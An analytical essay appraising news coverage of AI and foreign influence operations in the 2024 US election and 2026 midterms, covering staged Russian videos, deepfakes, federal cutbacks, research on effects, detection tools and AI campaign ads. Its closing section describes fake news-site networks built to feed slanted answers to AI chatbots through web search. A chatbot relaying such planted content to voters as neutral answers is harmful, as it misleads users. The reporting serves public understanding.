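ODNI and the FBI devoted much of their next briefing, on 23 September, to AI. Johnson covered the briefing for CyberScoop in *Adversaries' generative AI use isn't fooling the masses* (2024). Officials called generative AI a "malign influence accelerant" but said it was not yet a "revolutionary" tool. It helped foreign governments with tasks such as translation and let them produce more material, but it had not given them a new way to change minds.

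An ODNI official said foreign governments had to get around the restrictions built into many AI tools without being detected, develop sophisticated models of their own, and target and spread the resulting content effectively. "Foreign actors are behind in each of these three areas," the official said. The first two are partly alternatives, because a government with a good model of its own doesn't need to get around the restrictions on a commercial one, though it would still have to get the content to voters.

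Officials also described what each country was doing. The written version, ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024), has more detail than Johnson's story:

- **Russia** had made the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video. Some of it imitated or concerned prominent Americans, and some was about divisive issues such as immigration. Not all of it had spread widely online.
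- **Iran** used AI to write social media posts and articles for fake news sites, in English and Spanish. The subjects included the candidates and the war in Gaza.
- **China** used AI newsreaders and fake accounts with AI profile pictures to stir up arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion.

Johnson wrote that officials had not observed China-linked actors using AI "to target or influence U.S. elections". But ODNI denied only that China was using AI for any specific operation aimed at election outcomes, which does not rule out AI propaganda that reached voters during the campaign.

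The headline is the weakest part of the story because nobody at the briefing had established that the masses weren't fooled. Officials said the fakes were often poor and that software could usually identify them, but they declined to estimate the fakes' impact. Software's ability to detect a fake is little evidence that someone scrolling past it on a phone would notice.

Other reporters at the briefing chose different points. NPR's report, published by Michigan Public as *U.S. officials say Russia is embracing AI for its election influence efforts* (2024), quotes an official saying that AI-driven influence, previously seen in elections overseas, "is now happening here". It also reports that Russia had altered videos of Vice President Kamala Harris's speeches, using either ordinary editing tools or AI. Johnson left out these videos, which mixed real and fake material in the way Microsoft had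 found most convincing. For CNN, Lyngaas reported in *US intel says AI is boosting, but not revolutionizing, foreign efforts* (2024) that China and Iran had prepared AI fakes for the 2020 election but never released them.

Johnson's most serious omission was which side each country favoured. NPR and CNN both reported that Russia wanted to help Donald Trump and damage Harris, while Iran wanted to hurt Trump. Johnson included both countries' preferences in a story two weeks later. But he reported more about detection than NPR or CNN did. He quoted the official's remark that "the quality is not as believable as you might expect", and reported that ODNI was talking to AI companies about how to authenticate content and trace its makers.

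In his later story, CyberScoop's *OpenAI says it has disrupted 20-plus foreign influence networks in past year*, Johnson reported that OpenAI had found no evidence that its tools were helping these groups build viral audiences, and he connected this to the September briefing. The comparison is fair, but "influence networks" in the headline is too narrow, because some of the groups were using ChatGPT for hacking, such as debugging malicious software. OpenAI could also only report on the users it had caught. Johnson quoted the September briefing again, but this time without the word "yet" before "revolutionary". NPR and CNN both include the word, which was the officials' main caution about the future.

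### The staged Harris video

Johnson ended his September story with a Russian video that had probably done better than any of the AI fakes. In it, a woman claimed that Harris had hit her with a car in 2011 and driven off. There is no evidence for this. Officials told reporters that Russian operatives had staged the video without using AI, and Microsoft had reported that they used paid actors and spread the story through a website posing as a San Francisco television station. Johnson confusingly calls the video "synthetically manipulated media", although it was a false story performed on camera.

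The staged hit-and-run video is worth comparing with a real deepfake from the same month. In mid-September, Russian-language accounts posted a video of Harris with AI audio, in which she appeared to say that Trump refused to "even die with dignity". Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024) reports that the deepfake received tens of thousands of views on X after an RT correspondent shared it. The hit-and-run video received millions of impressions across several platforms. Views and impressions don't measure quite the same thing, and neither shows how many people believed what they saw, but the gap is large.

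Microsoft attributed the staged video to a Russian group it calls Storm-1516. The group typically had a supposed whistleblower or citizen journalist tell its story on a new video channel. Websites that seemed unconnected then reported the claim, Russian officials and sympathisers passed it on, and eventually Americans shared it without knowing where it came from. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, told PolitiFact (2024) that these tactics resembled the KGB's during the Cold War. In 1983, a newspaper the KGB had set up in India published a fake letter claiming that AIDS came from an American laboratory.

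The group's videos were not especially well made. In one, a man dressed as a park ranger accused Harris of killing an endangered rhinoceros in Zambia, and Microsoft called it "clearly scripted and unconvincing". If videos like these could spread, poor quality can't be the main reason the AI fakes did not. The third obstacle, distribution, is a better explanation. Better image and voice generators would therefore have helped Russia less than the officials' remarks about quality suggest, at least in 2024.

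### The last weeks of the campaign

Official language about AI varied in October and November. On 18 October, the FBI and CISA warned in a public notice, *Just So You Know* (2024), that generative AI had "lowered the barrier" to sophisticated influence campaigns and was making synthetic media "more compelling". The notice was more alarming than the September briefing but compatible with it, because it was meant to alert voters to what foreign governments could now make, while the September officials were judging how much difference AI had made.

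The hardest case to classify was a video that appeared on 16 October and drew nearly 5 million views on X in less than a day. It showed a man who claimed that Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, had sexually assaulted him as a student. Johnson himself called the video "seemingly AI-created" in CyberScoop's *US officials warn foreign disinformation from Russia may flood post-election period* (2024). His official sources were less specific. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) blamed Russia for the false claims and cited "several indicators of manipulation" but did not say that AI was responsible. Microsoft attributed the video to Storm-1516 with moderate confidence and noted that researchers disagreed about how, and how much, its makers had manipulated it.

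The public evidence doesn't settle whether AI produced the face or voice of the man in the video. He used the identity of a real former student at Walz's old school, who told The Washington Post that he had never met Walz. If AI did produce the face or voice, the video was a deepfake of an obscure person that reached millions, much as Microsoft had warned in April, and it is the best counterexample to the view that foreign AI fakes had little reach.

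Johnson's next two stories were about false evidence of voter fraud. CyberScoop's *Pennsylvania officials rebut false voter fraud claims from home and abroad* (2024) covers a video of someone tearing up Trump ballots, supposedly in Bucks County. The county's election board said the video was fake because the envelopes and other papers were not the county's. Linvill recognised the X account that first posted it as part of Storm-1516's network, and thought the performer was probably an immigrant hired in St Petersburg. Johnson updated his story after ODNI, the FBI and CISA confirmed that Russians had made the video.

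The same article covers a false claim by Cliff Maloney, a pro-Trump canvassing organiser, that nobody lived at an Erie address where 53 voters were registered. The address was a monastery, and the nuns who lived there replied that he could have learned this from a simple web search. In this part, Johnson mistakenly calls Al Schmidt the state's Democratic governor. Schmidt was its Republican secretary of state.

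On 1 November he reported on a video of a supposed Haitian immigrant boasting of having voted several times in Georgia. Federal agencies attributed the video to Russia without publishing the intelligence behind the judgement. In CyberScoop's *Georgia Secretary of State* (2024) he listed AI-generated content among Russia's "primary tools", but wrote that much of what Russian troll farms produced got very little engagement.

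The last joint statement before the vote, on 4 November, did not mention AI. ODNI, the FBI and CISA warned that Russia was "manufacturing videos and creating fake articles", citing a fake interview about election fraud in Arizona. The interview's makers may have used AI at some stage, but by then the agencies were mostly concerned with who had made a fake and whether it might lead to violence.

The most disruptive event on Election Day was an even cruder tactic, hoax bomb threats, which temporarily closed at least two polling places in Georgia, Johnson reported in CyberScoop's *False bomb threats at polling sites only blemish on Election Day* (2024). Under ODNI's definition, a foreign government that made such threats would have engaged in interference, not just influence. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, blamed Russia. The FBI said only that many of the threats "appear to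 originate from Russian email domains", which people outside Russia can also use.

### The federal retreat

Before 2024, CISA and the FBI talked regularly to social media companies about disinformation. Republicans attacked this work as censorship, particularly after CISA contradicted Trump's false claims about the 2020 election. CISA cut back its contact with the companies in 2022 as court challenges mounted. By mid-2024, Johnson was reporting that both agencies had largely stopped coordinating with the companies as regularly as they had in earlier elections, partly because of the lawsuits.

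The most important lawsuit was *Murthy v. Missouri*, in which two states and five social media users argued that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing lawful posts. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown that they were likely to suffer future harm that a court could trace to the officials and prevent with an order. The Court did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment, so CyberScoop's *CISA election, disinformation officials placed on administrative leave, sources say* (2025) goes too far in stating that the Court cleared CISA of suppressing speech.

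The ruling left the agencies free to resume contact, but the second Trump administration then dismantled much of the work:

- **FBI:** Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. Johnson covered her memo in CyberScoop's *DOJ disbands foreign influence task force, limits scope of FARA prosecutions* (2025). It also restricted criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people working for foreign governments to register, to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage". That could make another case like Tenet Media harder to bring.
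- **CISA:** The agency put its disinformation staff on leave the same month, along with ten regional election security advisers, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025). About 1,000 CISA employees had lost their jobs by November 2025, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025).
- **ODNI:** In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which tracked foreign disinformation campaigns. ODNI has since moved many of its duties to other offices, as the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) reports.
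- **State Department:** The Global Engagement Center, which coordinated responses to foreign propaganda, has also gone. Congress let its mandate lapse in December 2024, and the department closed its successor office the following April.

Supporters of the cuts argue that these units had strayed into domestic politics. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, called the FBI task force "highly politicized", according to Newsday. Kristi Noem, as homeland security secretary, said CISA had gone "far off-mission". Cost is a weaker argument for the cuts, since CISA had spent less than $2 million of its roughly $3 billion budget on disinformation work, as its former executive director Brandon Wales told Congress. The first Trump administration had also created both the task force and CISA. Timothy Haugh, who led the National Security Agency until his dismissal, told CNN (2026) that that administration's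 guidance had driven the work of protecting elections from foreign influence.

The Bucks County video gives some idea of what the cuts could mean. The county disowned it on a Thursday without federal help, and federal officials attributed it to Russia the next day. A county can recognise a fake of its own ballots, but it has no intelligence service to find out who made it. Kim Wyman, a former Republican secretary of state in Washington who later led CISA's election security work, expected large jurisdictions to adapt but told CyberScoop that small and medium-sized ones "were already struggling".

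## How large was the effect of AI on the election, and how well does his coverage hold up?

Most researchers who have looked back at the 2024 election think AI made little difference to the results. Johnson's stories that year contained good reasons to expect this, along with some alarm that now looks excessive. Neither he nor his sources could measure the effect on voters, which is still difficult to do. American campaigns used far more AI in the 2026 midterms, so 2024 is a limited guide to later elections.

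### Doubt and alarm in the 2024 stories

In CyberScoop's *Training days*, Johnson warned against overstating the threat and cited a study by Jon Bateman and Dean Jackson for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They reviewed ways of countering disinformation and noted that the few documented attempts to influence politics with deepfakes had mostly failed. In their view, repetition, an appealing story, the source's apparent authority, group loyalty and the viewer's state of mind can matter more than how realistic a fake looks, which is often not the main reason people believe it.

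That fits the staged Harris video, which spread widely without any AI. It is less reassuring about voice cloning, because someone who clones an election official's voice borrows that official's authority, which is one of the factors on Bateman and Jackson's list. Bateman and Jackson also had only a few cases to study, from before the 2024 campaign had properly begun.

In September Johnson reported in CyberScoop that intelligence officials would not estimate the impact of foreign AI content because, they said, doing so would partly require them to monitor social media activity that the First Amendment protects. Their judgement that AI was only an "accelerant" therefore rested on what foreign governments could make and distribute, not on how voters had reacted.

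Johnson was most alarmed in his January CyberScoop story on the fake Biden robocall. He wrote that the call made the danger of deepfakes in the 2024 election "viscerally real" and probably indicated what was to come that year. The line under the headline called it "a preview of election meddling to come". In the same article, he also wrote that the call's impact on voting "remains unclear" and that Biden won easily. He was right to be cautious about the impact, but the forecast was too strong, since the foreign operations he covered later in the year relied mostly on older methods.

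Kathy Sullivan, whose number Kramer had spoofed, believed that her side's quick response had done a lot to limit the damage. She may be right, but nobody knows how many people would have stayed home without it.

Michael Moore, the Arizona security official who helped run the December exercise, found the robocall unnerving because it was badly executed. He thought the audio was "basically a perfect clone of President Biden's voice," but he compared the caller to a criminal who uses a laser rifle to rob a convenience store and asked, "So what happens when people use these tools more intelligently?" Johnson, however, had described the same voice as monotone and robotic.

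Moore had a point about the execution. Kramer sent the message to thousands of people and displayed the phone number of a well-connected party figure, so it was almost certain to be exposed quickly. A single call asking an election clerk for passwords, like the one in the Arizona exercise, would have been much harder to notice. But the argument is hard to test, because its supporters can blame any failed fake on poor execution.

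### Could the robocall have changed the New Hampshire result?

A rough calculation gives an upper limit on the robocall's effect. In the official result, Biden received about 79,000 write-in votes and the runner-up, Dean Phillips, about 24,000, a margin of roughly 55,000. The highest official count of the calls is 13,235. If each call kept home one person who would otherwise have voted for Biden, he would have won by about 68,000 votes without the robocall. Kramer would have needed about five times as many calls, all of them successful, for Biden to lose the primary.

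The real effect was surely far smaller. Some calls presumably reached answering machines, some recipients would not have voted anyway, and some who recognised the trick may have become more determined to vote.

If one call in 50 had worked, about 265 people would have stayed at home. That would hardly affect a presidential primary, but it could decide a close race for a town office or a state legislative seat if the caller concentrated on one district.

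A vote margin also doesn't measure lost trust. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, reports in *AI and the 2024 Election Part III* that 88% of voters thought the 2024 election was run well, up from 59% in 2020. Most of the improvement came from Republicans, whose candidate had won this time. A general rise that large could easily hide some loss of trust caused by fakes.

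### What later studies found

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined a wider set of cases in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. For each one, they judged whether the maker meant to deceive and, if so, estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

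Of the 78 cases, 39 involved no deceptive intent. Some were parody, and others were wrong answers from chatbots. The most common harmless use was campaigning, where 19 of 22 cases seemed meant to improve a campaign's materials. One California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that, for the 39 deceptive cases, a photo editor, video editor or voice actor could have produced something similar for no more than a few hundred dollars. They noted that Kramer could have hired an impersonator, since his robocall was a fixed recording. They also cited the News Literacy Project, an education group, which found that misleading content made without AI appeared seven times as often as AI content in the misinformation it documented about the US election.

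The sample includes only cases that someone noticed, and another tracker, by the German Marshall Fund, listed 133 deepfakes over a slightly longer period. Four of the 78 cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, and at least one supposed AI video in the database featured a hired actor. The more important limit is that Kapoor and Narayanan measured intent and cost, but not how any of the fakes affected voters.

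Their case for a small effect also rests on demand. They argue that people seek out claims that suit views they already hold, so more false content mostly gives the same partisans more to choose from. This explains partisan rumours better than it explains false instructions about voting. A Democrat might believe that a primary vote is wasted if someone who sounds like Biden says so, even without wanting to hear it. R Street distinguishes lies about candidates, which rival campaigns have every reason to expose, from lies about how an election is run, which officials have to answer themselves because no rival has the same reason to. Its example of the second kind is the fake Bucks County ballot video, which it calls a deepfake, although the evidence points to a staged performance.

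AI fakes can also backfire. In August 2024 Donald Trump posted images that falsely suggested Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. Swift then endorsed Kamala Harris and said the fakes were part of why she made her choice public.

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay wrote the broadest review, *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), also for the Knight Institute. They concluded that people had overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes and that other factors, such as politicians' willingness to lie, mattered much more in 2024. They reasoned that AI misinformation must reach people and persuade them to have any effect. Reaching them is hard because voters already see more political messages than they can absorb, and most people get their news from a few sources they trust.

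Voters are also hard to persuade, and Simon and Altay draw on large experiments with ordinary campaigning to show this. In 2017, Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and found small but detectable effects on turnout. One fake video is unlikely to do much more than those hundreds of professional ads did.

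These results are strong evidence against a large national effect, but they apply less well to the cases Johnson worried about most. Kalla and Broockman's estimate is for general elections, when most voters already have a party to guide them. Voters in primaries and local races have less to guide them. Messages that mislead people about how voting works also have a different purpose from ads that praise a candidate. Simon and Altay acknowledge that AI content could matter more where little other information is available.

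Both pairs of researchers had also predicted, before the 2024 results were in, that AI would matter less than people feared. They deserve some credit for that, since the feared wave of successful fakes didn't come, but they were not neutral judges of the evidence.

### What researchers could not see

Mia Hoffmann, a research fellow at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, told TIME that it was hard to determine AI's influence on voters because researchers depend on the big platforms for data, and the platforms had limited what they shared. Twitter, now X, had ended free access to the interface that researchers used to collect posts. Meta had shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for following what spread on Facebook and Instagram.

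Although no effect was visible in 2024, AI fakes could still have had small effects in particular places. Researchers would struggle to detect a shift of a few hundred votes in one county, even with full access to the platforms. They would be much less likely to miss fakes that had swayed millions of people, and an effect that large is unlikely because mass persuasion is weak and most of the fakes had limited reach.

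### Were detection tools keeping up?

In September 2024 Johnson wrote that experts had expected an endless contest between people who make fakes and people who build software to detect them, but "thus far, that hasn't happened." His evidence was that voters, officials and journalists in the United States, Taiwan, India and elsewhere had often identified foreign deepfakes quickly, and that officials said the available tools worked.

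This was a fair account of what officials believed, but a weak test of the tools. Undetected fakes don't appear in the record, and people often expose a fake by checking its facts, without any software. The video accusing Tim Walz of assault appeared three weeks later, and researchers could not agree on how it was made.

The statement would be hard to defend now. Capital News Service's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026) reports that none of the detectors in a test was fully reliable. Matthew Wright, who leads a deepfake-detection project at the Rochester Institute of Technology, called the best commercial tools "so-so". Full reliability is a high standard, and the finding does not show how often the tools fail. But a newsroom deciding whether to publish a leaked recording the night before an election needs better detection than that.

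AI companies have put more effort into marking content when their tools create it. In May 2026 OpenAI included watermarks, hidden signals that software can read, in its plans for the midterms, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms*. Such marks can help. When Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, posted an altered image of a political opponent in June, Google's Gemini flagged most or all of it as made or edited with Google's own AI. But Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* cites a finding by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, that watermarks and identifying data often disappear as content moves between platforms. People can also avoid watermarks by choosing a tool that doesn't add them.

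### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns mostly held back from using AI in 2024. A study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, found that they feared a bad reaction from the press and the public. By 2026 many campaigns, especially Republican ones, had lost that fear. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that few Democrats were using AI in ads.

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, was a frequent target. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm, released an ad in which a fake Talarico reads his real social media posts to the camera. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reports that the fake Talarico also comments on the posts, saying "So true. So true." Hany Farid, an expert on digital forgery, argued in a story carried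 by KION, a California television station, that seeing a candidate read such posts aloud "lands differently" and that the ad could reasonably count as deceptive. The ad had a label in a corner, but the type was so small and faint that Farid missed it on first viewing.

In June a conservative group, Citizens for Sanity, posted six more AI ads about Talarico within several days. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, checked them against his record. One shows him in a dress, singing that he likes "changing the gender of all your offspring", although he had said he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Another shows him rolling out a welcome mat at the border. He had used that image himself, but had added that the door should have a lock. The ads received about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook. Each time an ad appears on a screen counts as an impression,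 so the number of people who saw them was probably lower.

These ads somewhat weaken Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about cost. Adrian Shelley, the Texas director of the consumer group Public Citizen, told Tuquero that such scenes would once have needed "a full movie studio". That is an exaggeration, since satirists have long used lookalikes. But without AI, a lifelike scene of a candidate performing a musical number would have been much harder to produce than an edited photo, and would probably have cost more than a few hundred dollars.

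The spending figures rose quickly through the autumn:

| Published | AI ads counted | Spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2026 | Almost 170 | $80 million | Franz and Ridout |
| 16 October 2026 | 220 | At least $137 million | Greenwood |
| 12 November 2026 | Not given | $187 million | Deck |

The first row comes from *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, by the political scientists Franz and Ridout (2026). The second is a count by the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that monitors political advertising, reported in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). This count includes ads made only partly by AI, so not all of the money went on deepfakes.

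Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the final figure was more than 3,000 times the amount for 2024, and that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. This implies that campaigns spent less than about $62,000 on such ads in 2024, which is why the multiple is so large. Even $187 million is a small share of what American campaigns spend, since Simon and Altay put spending on the whole 2024 election cycle at more than $15 billion.

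More than 70% of the AI campaign videos did not disclose that they used AI, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. By December 2025, 26 states had laws on political deepfakes, according to The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*. Most of these laws require disclosure or ban deepfakes just before an election. The Texas ban covers only the last 30 days before an election, so it did not apply to ads released in March and June.

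Disclosure laws also achieved little in 2024. R Street found no documented case of a state enforcing one that year. In Indiana, Mike Braun's campaign for governor aired an ad with an altered image of his opponent's rally, without the label that state law required. The campaign then added the label and kept running the ad, and faced no penalty.

None of these figures measures how the ads affected voters. In June Shelley said their actual impact "remains to be seen". Most of these ads were attack ads from known political groups, so experiments on ordinary political advertising are a reasonable starting point, and they suggest a small effect. But those experiments did not test ads that faked an opponent's words.

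### Conversation instead of deepfakes

Experiments published in 2025 suggest that AI can change political views through conversation. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes one from the journal *Nature*, in which researchers randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to talk with a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. The scale measured how people rated the candidates, so this doesn't mean that 3.9% of them would have switched their vote. The shift is still notable for one short conversation, given how little ordinary advertising achieves.

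In response to earlier experiments of this kind, Simon and Altay had already pointed out that researchers pay participants to talk to the chatbot, whereas a campaign would have to find willing voters, which currently costs more than conventional methods. They also suggested that chatbots persuade mainly by offering facts and answering people's specific objections, which might make them less useful for spreading falsehoods. They left that question open because a chatbot can also select true facts to support a dubious conclusion.

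Campaigns may try to solve the first problem by telephone. A Republican operative told Axios that AI agents would eventually call voters and try to win them over. After the New Hampshire robocall, the FCC ruled that calls in an AI voice generally need the recipient's consent, which would limit such calls considerably.

Voters who choose to ask a chatbot about politics are easier to reach, and Johnson's most relevant later story is about an attempt to influence the answers they get. His 2025 reporting had followed the federal government's retreat from work on disinformation. *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates* (Johnson, 2026) continued that subject in July, after firings at the Election Assistance Commission. By December, his author page at CyberScoop listed stories on AI regulation in Congress and on two states' lawsuits over child sexual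 abuse material made with the chatbot Grok.

*The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026), published three weeks before the midterms, reported that someone had set up networks of fake local news sites in at least 14 states, with names such as "Peach State Bulletin". The sites repeated hundreds of times, with small variations, that a certain candidate was "the stronger choice" on housing, taxes or some other issue. No human reader would find this persuasive. But the sites cited one another and explicitly allowed AI companies' web crawlers, which many real news sites block. When a voter asked a chatbot which candidate was better on housing, it might search the web and find an answer that someone had written for it.

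Johnson's source was VisionHeight, an Israeli company that sells threat intelligence and so benefits from concern about threats. The company did not identify who was responsible. Its strongest evidence was that Perplexity, an AI search service, had cited one of the sites as the first source for an answer. Johnson gave no figures for how many voters received answers based on the sites. He also wrote that the operation could "essentially train the AI", which is misleading. He described a chatbot looking up a page when someone asks a question, which does not require the underlying model to change. The influence could end once the search service stopped returning the page.

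In the same article, Johnson himself wrote that influence campaigns on social media mostly get "little to no traction" with Americans, a more sceptical position than he took in his January 2024 robocall story. His new concern also fits the research better. Races for the state legislature or a local judgeship get little news coverage, so a chatbot has few other pages to draw on. Simon and Altay thought AI content might have a stronger effect in these conditions.
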